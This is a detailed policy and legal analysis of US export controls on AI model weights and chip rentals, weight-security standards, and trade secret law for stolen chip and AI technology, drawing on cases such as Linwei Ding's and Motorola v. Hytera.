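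A closed model could also escape control if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it was over the basic threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as a scale that floats upwards as developers publish better models. This is sensible, since there is little point in withholding a model from a rival who can download one that is just as good.

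The comparison was hard to make, however, because it was based on the number of training operations rather than the models' abilities. A company had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as good as someone else's, and that number depends on who does the training. Companies could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

BIS required a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country. AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. If a recipient was headquartered outside the United States and these 18, officials would have presumed that a licence should be denied. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a French company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed an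 American licence to send its weights to Singapore.

BIS waived the licence for deemed exports of 4E091 weights to foreign engineers who were permanent, regular employees of a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers and could hardly have worked without this waiver, but it meant that the rule added no new barrier to theft by insiders.

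### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could store its weights abroad without applying for a licence if the data centre met certain security conditions. The exception excluded data centres in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the conditions applied everywhere else, so an American company's data centre would have had to meet them in London as well as in Malaysia.

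The data centre had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that it did. BIS forbade windows in the core server areas and required either 24-hour guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used.

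Operators had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, or for an organisation on the Entity List. They also had to carry out additional checks on people who had worked for ordinary Chinese companies, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The most technical condition limited how fast data could leave. For every interface that could give direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the output rate needed for the interface's proper purpose and cap output at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, access had to go through a narrow, well-defined programming interface that the operator had secured against extraction.

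A simple calculation shows how strict this was. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

At four bytes per token, that rate is about 16,000 tokens of text a second, which a popular chatbot service easily exceeds. Nearly every commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow interface. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second, with no cap, could transfer the whole file out in less than a day.

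BIS also added a red flag for cloud providers to its list of circumstances that should make an exporter suspect a violation. It applied when a provider rented out computing power to help train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. Such a customer might well export the finished weights to its home country. BIS warned that if the customer did so without a licence, the provider could have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was to ask about the customer's plans and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

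BIS did not restrict access to model outputs, so the rule did nothing to prevent distillation. A data centre approved under the rule could sell customers elsewhere access to a model through an API, or rent them chips for running models.

### Legally in effect and never enforced

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it had told its staff not to enforce it and would rescind it. The Federal Register record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) includes the department's formal plan to rescind it.

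An American agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, and cannot do it with a press release. BIS issued no such regulation for 18 months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress 60 days to reject them by a special procedure.

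Commerce argued that its announcement only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026. It compared the announcement with the Education Department's earlier one-year suspension of penalties for student borrowers who missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued, so their obligations had not changed. Commerce, by contrast, had in effect permanently set aside the licensing and reporting duties for everyone. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that the announcement was an internal matter.

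GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress, and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed its repeal. The decision was advisory and did not oblige BIS to enforce the rule. A company that sent 4E091 weights to a data centre in India in early 2026 therefore still legally needed a licence or an exception, even though BIS had promised not to ask for one. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory have brought one over such a transfer, although the company would have had a strong defence based on the government's announcement.

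The eCFR still contained the licence exception for weights on 7 August 2026. BIS removed entry 4E091 and most of the rest of the framework in a rule issued on 19 November. Unpublished weights now have no entry of their own. The general rules presumably still apply to them, so an American company would need a licence to send its weights to an organisation on the Entity List, but no rule applies specifically to the most capable models.

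### The training threshold and the models of 2026

BIS based its threshold on the number of operations used to train a model because leading developers had been multiplying the computing power they used for their largest models every year, and it expected them to continue. By that reasoning, the most capable models would also be the ones that took the most operations to train.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave a reason to doubt this. In the article, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The same post adds that the figure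 includes later training stages, so Anthropic counted in roughly the same way as entry 4E091 did.

If BIS had enforced the entry, most of Anthropic's models from 2026 could therefore have been exported to any country without a licence, unless the recipient or the use required one. The statement allows for exceptions among the largest models, and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that these may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold might then have covered the best models but missed those just behind them, which a rival would also want.

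The threshold became outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ in December 2026. Nothing in the entry corrected for these gains, since the exclusion for models no better than open ones could only narrow the control.

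Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion about AI regulation in general. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

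Anthropic made that proposal for safety rules, and it would work less well for exports. Llama 3.1, which is free to download, exceeded 10²⁵ operations in 2024. With the lower figure, regulators would have to rely mostly on the awkward comparison with open models to decide which weights are worth controlling.

Officials would also have trouble checking any figure. IT之家 reports that developers usually keep their training totals secret from competitors and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. BIS would have depended on companies to count their own operations honestly.

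A threshold could instead use a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A count of operations does at least include that stage. Benchmarks test the finished model directly, but a developer could try to avoid a licence by making its model score badly. A workable rule would probably need more than one measure and the power to update them quickly.

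### Renting chips abroad

Efficient training also makes rented computing power more valuable. Three months on 10,000 rented H100s, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, may now be enough to train a strong model.

The Export Control Reform Act covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. The customer sends data and receives results, and neither is usually a controlled item. BIS therefore does not treat providing cloud computing as an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, BIS has tried since 2009 to clarify how its rules apply to such services.

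Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) describes data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East that rent out advanced chips to customers in countries where the chips could not be sent without a licence. These rentals still carry legal risk. If a customer can access controlled technology on the server, such as a chip design file, that access can count as an export. American citizens and companies may also need a licence to support certain activities, wherever the computer is.

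Entry 4E091 had let BIS regulate chip rental indirectly. Although renting out the chips was not an export, a customer who took the finished weights home was exporting them, and the red flag made the cloud provider responsible for asking about it. Now that the entry is gone, BIS relies on the November 2026 licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Using chip export controls to restrict rented computing power works best for new chips. A data centre that already has its chips imports nothing when it signs up a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security could argue that the chips now have a new end use, since the Export Administration Regulations count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, but it would have to show that renting out time on a machine changes the machine's use. If the data centre is in the United States,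 no chips are exported.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then issue licences for remote access and penalise violations. According to Freshfields' summary of the definition, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The person must have been at least negligent about the access being remote.

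Passing the bill would not by itself stop anyone from renting a chip, because BIS would still have to decide which items, customers and uses to restrict. The agency could limit the rules to training large models for Chinese companies or make them much broader.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, brought it up under a shortened procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July 2026, when Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024,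 stalled in the Senate. The current bill will also lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, endorses the bill in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but finds the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. A narrow definition would encourage providers to repackage their services to avoid it, while a very broad one could require a licence for routine commercial computing unrelated to AI.

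The Cloud Security Act, a more modest proposal that two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Providers see who pays and how much computing power a customer uses, so their reports could be valuable. But a provider has little reason to report a suspicious customer it profits from.

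### How well companies guard their weights

A licence requirement restricts what the lawful holder of model weights may do with them. An intruder who copies the weights to a server in China also exports them without a licence, but a foreign intelligence service that is already breaking into computers will not be deterred by an export offence. The AI Diffusion Rule could have hindered thieves only through its security requirements, which applied to weights stored abroad. A company that kept its weights in the United States was not exporting them, so it needed no licence even if its security was poor.

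The usual measure of that security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff and tampering with hardware. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Resources that RAND assumed |
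|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber services | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

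For the middle levels, RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to attempt break-ins. It judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The storage conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule are closer to RAND's advice for SL3 than for SL5, so they would have made theft harder for criminals and insiders without assuring protection against a determined state.

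Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced safeguards called ASL-3 with its Claude Opus 4 model. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. That limit is based on the same arithmetic as BIS's six-month test. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against criminals and most other non-state attackers. It expressly left out sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company, the attackers that matter most for state-linked theft.

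Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses the RAND scale, recommending, for example, SL2 for models that could give serious help with a cyberattack and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security controls for highly capable models without assigning them a RAND level. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and cited RAND's view of SL5 as an example of protection that a company cannot achieve alone. None of the companies claims in these documents to have reached SL4 or SL5.

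Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

### Whether to control weights again

Supporters of a new control can point out that weights are the most concentrated form of what the chip rules are meant to protect. Running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training one. A terabyte of weights just fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s, chips that BIS now licenses for China. A thief would need many more servers to offer the model to millions of users, but a military laboratory might need only a few.

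An export control would also cover transfers that trade secret law does not restrict. Because an American developer owns its secret, trade secret law lets it give its weights to a foreign partner or place them in a foreign data centre with weak security. An owner who fails to protect a secret only risks losing the right to sue. A licence requirement would let the government insist on better security before the weights leave the country, which matters more as American companies build more of their data centres abroad.

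In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said would have severely harmed industry and the country's interests. Its main objection was the harm to industry, and part of that objection concerned the rule's worldwide limits on chips, which a new control on weights need not repeat. The rule's extension to foreign-made weights is harder to defend, because a European developer who had to ask Washington for permission to export its own model would have a good reason to look for chips elsewhere.

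Such a control also makes sense only while closed models are clearly better than open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rule expressly exempted intentional publication, so a company that might have needed a licence to send a model to one customer in Brazil could have published the weights worldwide without one.

A security requirement for every developer of a sufficiently capable model, wherever it keeps the weights, would address theft better than export controls. BIS has already drafted much of this requirement in its storage conditions. But its authority comes from an export statute, and a company that keeps its weights on a server in California is not exporting them, so Congress would probably have to pass a separate law. Export licences could then address the narrower problem of owners who want to send their weights abroad.

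## Trade secret law: what an owner or prosecutor must prove

The US control list has no entry for model weights, so a developer whose weights are stolen depends mainly on trade secret law. The owner or a prosecutor must prove after the theft that each item taken was a trade secret. Prosecutors can win a conviction and still fail to prove this for many of the items. According to the defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the jury that convicted Linwei Ding on all 14 counts also found that prosecutors had not proved 97 of the 112 trade secrets they alleged.

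### The four parts of the definition

Almost any technical or commercial information can qualify as a trade secret under the federal definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, but the owner has to specify it. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) reports that Applied Predictive Technologies, a business analytics company, accused a competitor of taking 14 secrets and lost in January 2026 because it had described them too generally. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* quotes a judge in another software case who compared such a plaintiff to someone who reports the theft of a secret apple pie recipe but never identifies the secret part. A chip company therefore has to identify something as specific as the layout of a particular circuit, not just "our chip architecture." Appeals courts disagree about how early an owner must give this detail,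 according to Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lets owners start collecting evidence from the defendant first.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Prosecutors have to prove those measures, but they need not "prove a negative" by showing that nobody ever disclosed the secret, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*. That rule comes from the appeal of Walter Liew, who sold white-pigment secrets to Pangang. The measures need not be perfect. RAND considers its highest security level out of reach for now, so a court is unlikely to demand it, and a developer with ordinary good security could probably still claim a trade secret after a foreign intelligence service broke in. Passwords that protect the information don't count as trade secrets themselves.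 The Third Circuit held that they have no economic value of their own, since they only guard valuable information and a company can change them in seconds, according to Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*.

Third, the information must have economic value because others do not know it. Until 2016 the statute referred to "the public" here. It now refers to other people who could profit from the information, in practice usually competitors, so a technique that every chip designer knows is not a trade secret even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. The value may be potential. Knowing which experiments failed can also be valuable, because it saves a rival from repeating them.

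A trade secret can also lose its value without any leak. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Texas lawsuit between CreateAI, a former pioneer of self-driving trucks, and Bot Auto, which CreateAI's former chief executive founded. CreateAI's claimed secrets include its methods for labelling road data, which may be much less useful to a developer working with a newer kind of machine learning. Model weights could lose their value even faster, once an equally good open-weight model appears.

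Finally, competitors must not be able to readily discover the information by proper means. The word "readily" matters because competitors could work out almost any technical secret with enough time and money.

| | Reasonable measures | Value from secrecy | Difficulty of finding it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Encrypted files; confidentiality agreements with the foundry and other suppliers | Saves a rival years of design work | A buyer can photograph the chip layer by layer, but needs a specialised laboratory and a lot of time |
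| Data-centre scheduling system | Access only for engineers who need it; code stays on the owner's servers | Gets more work out of the same chips | Customers see how fast their jobs run, but not how the software assigns them |
| Closed model weights | Few copies; approval by two people; limits on outgoing data | Saves the cost of training, unless a free model is as good | Customers see answers, from which they cannot readily work out the full set of weights |
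| Training recipe partly described in a paper | Review of papers before publication; confidentiality agreements with staff | Only what the paper leaves out | A skilled researcher may be able to fill the gaps |

The training recipe is the hardest of these to protect. If a paper gives the model's architecture and the amount of training data but leaves out the mixture of sources and the order in which they were used, only the omitted details can still be secret. A combination of details can also qualify as a trade secret when some of them are public. A defendant would argue that any competent laboratory could have filled the gaps with a few small experiments. The owner's best answer would be its own records showing that finding the right settings took hundreds of training runs.

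### What courts have decided about AI

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a set of model weights is a trade secret. The closest decision, in Ding's case, concerns the systems used to train and run models. Ding's lawyers told the jury that the copied documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

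The secrets in that case covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department. The scheduling system in the table therefore has the best support from a verdict. Model weights should meet the definition at least as easily, because they sit in an identifiable file, outsiders never see them, and the owner can show what it spent on training. But the jury rejected most of the alleged secrets, so claiming everything in a stolen folder is risky.

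In March 2026, a federal court in California considered a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block a state law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The judge accepted that datasets "could" qualify as trade secrets but refused to suspend the law, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry instead of evidence about its own data, according to the business association EACCNY. A developer with better evidence could still succeed.

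### Misappropriation and lawful copying

A defendant can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. In a civil suit, someone who receives stolen files from a consultant is liable if they knew or had reason to know the files were stolen. An innocent recipient can also become liable. For example, if a foundry mistakenly emails one customer's layout to another, the second customer may not use it after learning that it is the first customer's trade secret, unless it has already materially changed its position in reliance on the layout.

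Use of the trade secrets was unusually easy to prove against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, two of whom downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents. *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Judge Hamilton, 2024) recounts that small errors in Motorola's code then appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's code.

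An AI model may contain no such traces of copying. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, training code shapes a model's weights but does not appear in them, and it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a particular ability without the defendant's internal records. An owner can still sue over the acquisition alone, but without proof of use it will have trouble showing that the defendant profited, and damages often depend on that.

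The owner must also connect the theft to the company it is suing. xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging two xAI employees to take source code with them when they changed jobs. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that OpenAI had told them to take it (Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*). She dismissed the suit for good in June 2026, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). xAI had objected that it could not find evidence of encouragement until the court let it see OpenAI's documents. An owner whose engineers leave for a Chinese company would face the same problem and would be less likely to get the documents.

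Improper means include spying, electronic or otherwise, and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. An otherwise legal act may also be improper. In 1970 an appeals court ruled under Texas law against photographers who had flown over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant, although they had not trespassed. The current federal statute exempts "any other lawful means of acquisition", so it is unclear how far that reasoning applies in federal cases. It is also unclear whether developers who copy a model by querying it are using improper means.

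Trade secret law allows competitors to develop the same thing independently, as well as to reverse engineer it. A company that fears a lawsuit can use a "clean room", in which engineers who have never seen the other company's secrets work only from a description of what the product should do. The company needs good records because it may have to show a court who knew what.

Hytera described its later H-Series radios as a clean-room redesign. After a week-long hearing, Judge Martha Pacold found in August 2025 that they were substantially the same as the radios at issue in the trial. She ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest (*Motorola Solutions, Inc., et al. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025). Hytera appealed, and Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*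 reports that the appeals judges seemed unsure that the original royalty order covered the new radios.

### Criminal charges

To prove theft under section 1832, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Economic espionage under section 1831 does not require proof of profit, injury or a link to commerce, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state, which they failed to do against Ding.

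Theft carries a maximum prison term of ten years, and espionage 15. An individual also faces a fine of up to $250,000 for each theft count, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. For an organisation, the fine can reach three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided. A company that saved $70 million on research could face a fine of $210 million.

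Both offences can also support charges of racketeering or money laundering, according to the Congressional Research Service. Prosecutors brought such a racketeering charge against Huawei, which they accused of copying source code for internet routers and of taking a competitor's robotic arm out of a laboratory to photograph and measure it. On 24 November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud but acquitted it of racketeering, according to KSL's *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*. Huawei plans to appeal. Prosecutors had announced the first charges in early 2019. Huawei's Entity List restrictions began a few months later and had been in force for more than seven years by the time of the verdict.

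### Civil suits and seizure

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A court can bar the defendant from using or disclosing the secret. In exceptional circumstances, it can instead allow continued use in return for a royalty. The judge in Hytera's case did this because a worldwide ban could cause difficulties during the pandemic.

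Damages can cover the owner's losses plus any of the defendant's gains not already counted in those losses, or they can consist of the defendant's profits alone. A court can also award a reasonable royalty. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court may add punitive damages of up to twice that amount and order the defendant to pay the owner's attorney's fees.

The Act also allows seizure without notice. If an engineer is about to board a flight to Shanghai with a laptop full of process recipes, a court can send federal marshals to take the laptop before the engineer knows about the lawsuit. The owner must show that the engineer would ignore or evade an ordinary order, has the files, and would hide or destroy them if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days, and an owner who obtains a wrongful seizure may owe damages. Judges rarely grant such orders.

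### Import bans

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission, a US agency, block imports made with stolen trade secrets. The owner of the secrets must show that the imports threaten to destroy or substantially injure an American industry. The owner receives no damages but doesn't need to find the foreign company's assets, because customs officers enforce the ban at the border. The president can overturn a ban within 60 days.

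In 2011 the Federal Circuit upheld an import ban on railway wheels from the Chinese company TianRui, even though the theft had taken place entirely in China. The same reasoning would apply to a chip made from a stolen layout. It would not help much with model weights, because the Federal Circuit decided in 2015, in a case about digital models of teeth, that the International Trade Commission has no power over data sent electronically. An import ban also does little to a company that doesn't need American customers, such as Huawei, which sells its AI processors mainly in China.

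### When the theft happens abroad

Section 1837 extends the law to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Congress wrote this section in 1996 for criminal cases and added a right to bring civil suits twenty years later. Hytera argued that "offense" still meant only a crime. The Seventh Circuit rejected this in July 2024, mainly because section 1837 refers to the whole chapter, which now includes civil suits.

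The engineers had taken Motorola's files in Malaysia, but Hytera had shown the resulting radios at American trade shows. Hamilton held that marketing a product that contains a secret counts as using the secret. That use satisfied section 1837 and allowed Motorola to recover Hytera's worldwide profits from the stolen secrets. Motorola did not have to connect each foreign sale to a trade show.

Motorola recovered much less under copyright law. To recover profits from foreign sales, it had to prove an infringement completed in the United States, and it argued that the engineers had downloaded the code from a server in Illinois. But Motorola kept copies of the database on servers around the world and could not show which one they had used. If an AI company stores code in several countries, the amount it recovers could depend on whether it logged where each download came from.

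The jury had awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the trial judge cut to $543.7 million. The appeals court upheld the $407.4 million awarded for trade secret theft, made up of $135.8 million for Hytera's profits and twice that, $271.6 million, in punitive damages. This part covers only May 2016 to June 2019 because the Act did not apply earlier. The court sent the remaining $136.3 million, for copyright infringement, back to the trial court for a large reduction.

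Clifner (2026), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, disputes this reading, arguing that the court wrongly equated "offense" with "misappropriation" and so exposed companies to worldwide liability for a single American act, even if that act did not cause the foreign losses. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) finds the ruling hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Rejects Request to Review the Extraterritorial Reach*). The decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but at least three trial courts elsewhere, including one in northern California, have endorsed the reasoning it adopted.

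The dispute matters less when someone copies files from an office in California, because the theft itself then happens in the United States. It matters a great deal when an engineer takes an American company's chip designs from a foreign supplier and the buyer never brings its product to the United States. In that case, even the Seventh Circuit's broad reading may not cover the theft.

### Secrets that become public

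Once a secret is public, nobody can make it secret again. The person who published it may owe damages, but competitors who innocently read it are free to use it. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then anyone could find them.

A court order can stop a disclosure only before it happens, so speed matters. State-linked theft may do less damage to secrecy, because the thief usually wants to keep the information from others. A process recipe that reaches one Chinese factory is still secret from everyone else, and the owner keeps its rights against them.

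### Collecting money and arresting suspects

A trade secret owner who wins an American judgment against a foreign company may be unable to collect the money. In 2019 a California court awarded ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, $845 million against XTAL, a small company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary. XTAL was already bankrupt. ASML received most of XTAL's intellectual property but had little prospect of collecting the award.

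Motorola had to pursue Hytera for years, even though Hytera has assets and customers in many countries. By July 2026, more than six years after the verdict, Hytera had paid $232 million towards the original judgment of $631.6 million, or 37 per cent, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026). Motorola had also received $61 million in royalties. The original judgment included interest and legal costs, and the final one will be smaller when the court recalculates the copyright damages.

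Courts can pressure a company that wants to keep selling outside China. In April 2024 the trial court banned worldwide sales of Hytera's two-way radios and fined the company $1 million a day until it withdrew a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera continues to use stolen trade secrets*. A company that sells only in China would have much less reason to obey such an order.

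Individuals are harder to bring to court than companies. Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2025, and a judge fined it $50 million in March 2026. Of the seven employees prosecutors had charged, one pleaded guilty and the other six still have warrants out for them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). China has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not extradite its own citizens.

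Police can still arrest suspects who travel. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States. A judge there sentenced him in 2022 to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

### Owners who stay silent, and trials that reveal too much

Some owners never report a theft. A company may not want customers and investors to know about its poor security, or may fear losing business in China. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right,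 but this was hard for a company to judge without help from investigators.

Companies are generally willing to sue over trade secrets. Owners filed more than 1,500 such suits in federal courts in 2025, the most in a decade, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. But announcing that a foreign state has been inside the network carries different risks from suing a known competitor. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, but this rule does not cover private companies.

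A trial can also expose information the thief did not take, because the owner must describe its secret precisely, as Applied Predictive found, and the defendant has a right to examine the evidence. Section 1835 requires courts to issue whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to keep trade secrets confidential. A judge may, for example, let only the other side's lawyers and experts read source code, and only on a computer with no internet connection. Before ordering any disclosure, the judge must let the owner explain under seal why the information should stay confidential. In criminal cases, the government can appeal a disclosure order without waiting for the trial to end.

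Prosecutors can sometimes avoid showing the secret at all. In a 1998 case about the manufacturing process for a cancer drug, the Third Circuit held that prosecutors charging attempt or conspiracy need not prove that the information was really a trade secret, only that the defendants believed it was. This rule suits undercover operations, in which agents can offer worthless documents. If prosecutors charge a completed theft, they must prove to the jury that the stolen files contained a trade secret.

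## Proving that a theft was meant to benefit a government: the Linwei Ding case

In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person an American jury had convicted of economic espionage over AI technology, according to the Justice Department. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Chhabria accepted that Ding had stolen Google's secrets and had later hoped to do business with the Chinese state, but he found that prosecutors had not proved Ding already had the state in mind when he copied the files.

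### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets he took into seven categories. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip: the specifications of its main components, the machines Google builds around it, and the software that manages it. Two cover the hardware and software of Google's systems for the graphics processors (GPUs) it buys from Nvidia. The other two cover the design and software of the SmartNIC, a custom network card that takes over networking from a server's central processor.

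The files were largely specifications and design documents, so a foundry could not have made chips from them. A defence expert, Steve Novak, told the jury it was "very implausible" that anyone could use them to rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), prosecutors said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years. Both claims may be right, since design documents can save a team years of failed attempts but the team still has to build the system.

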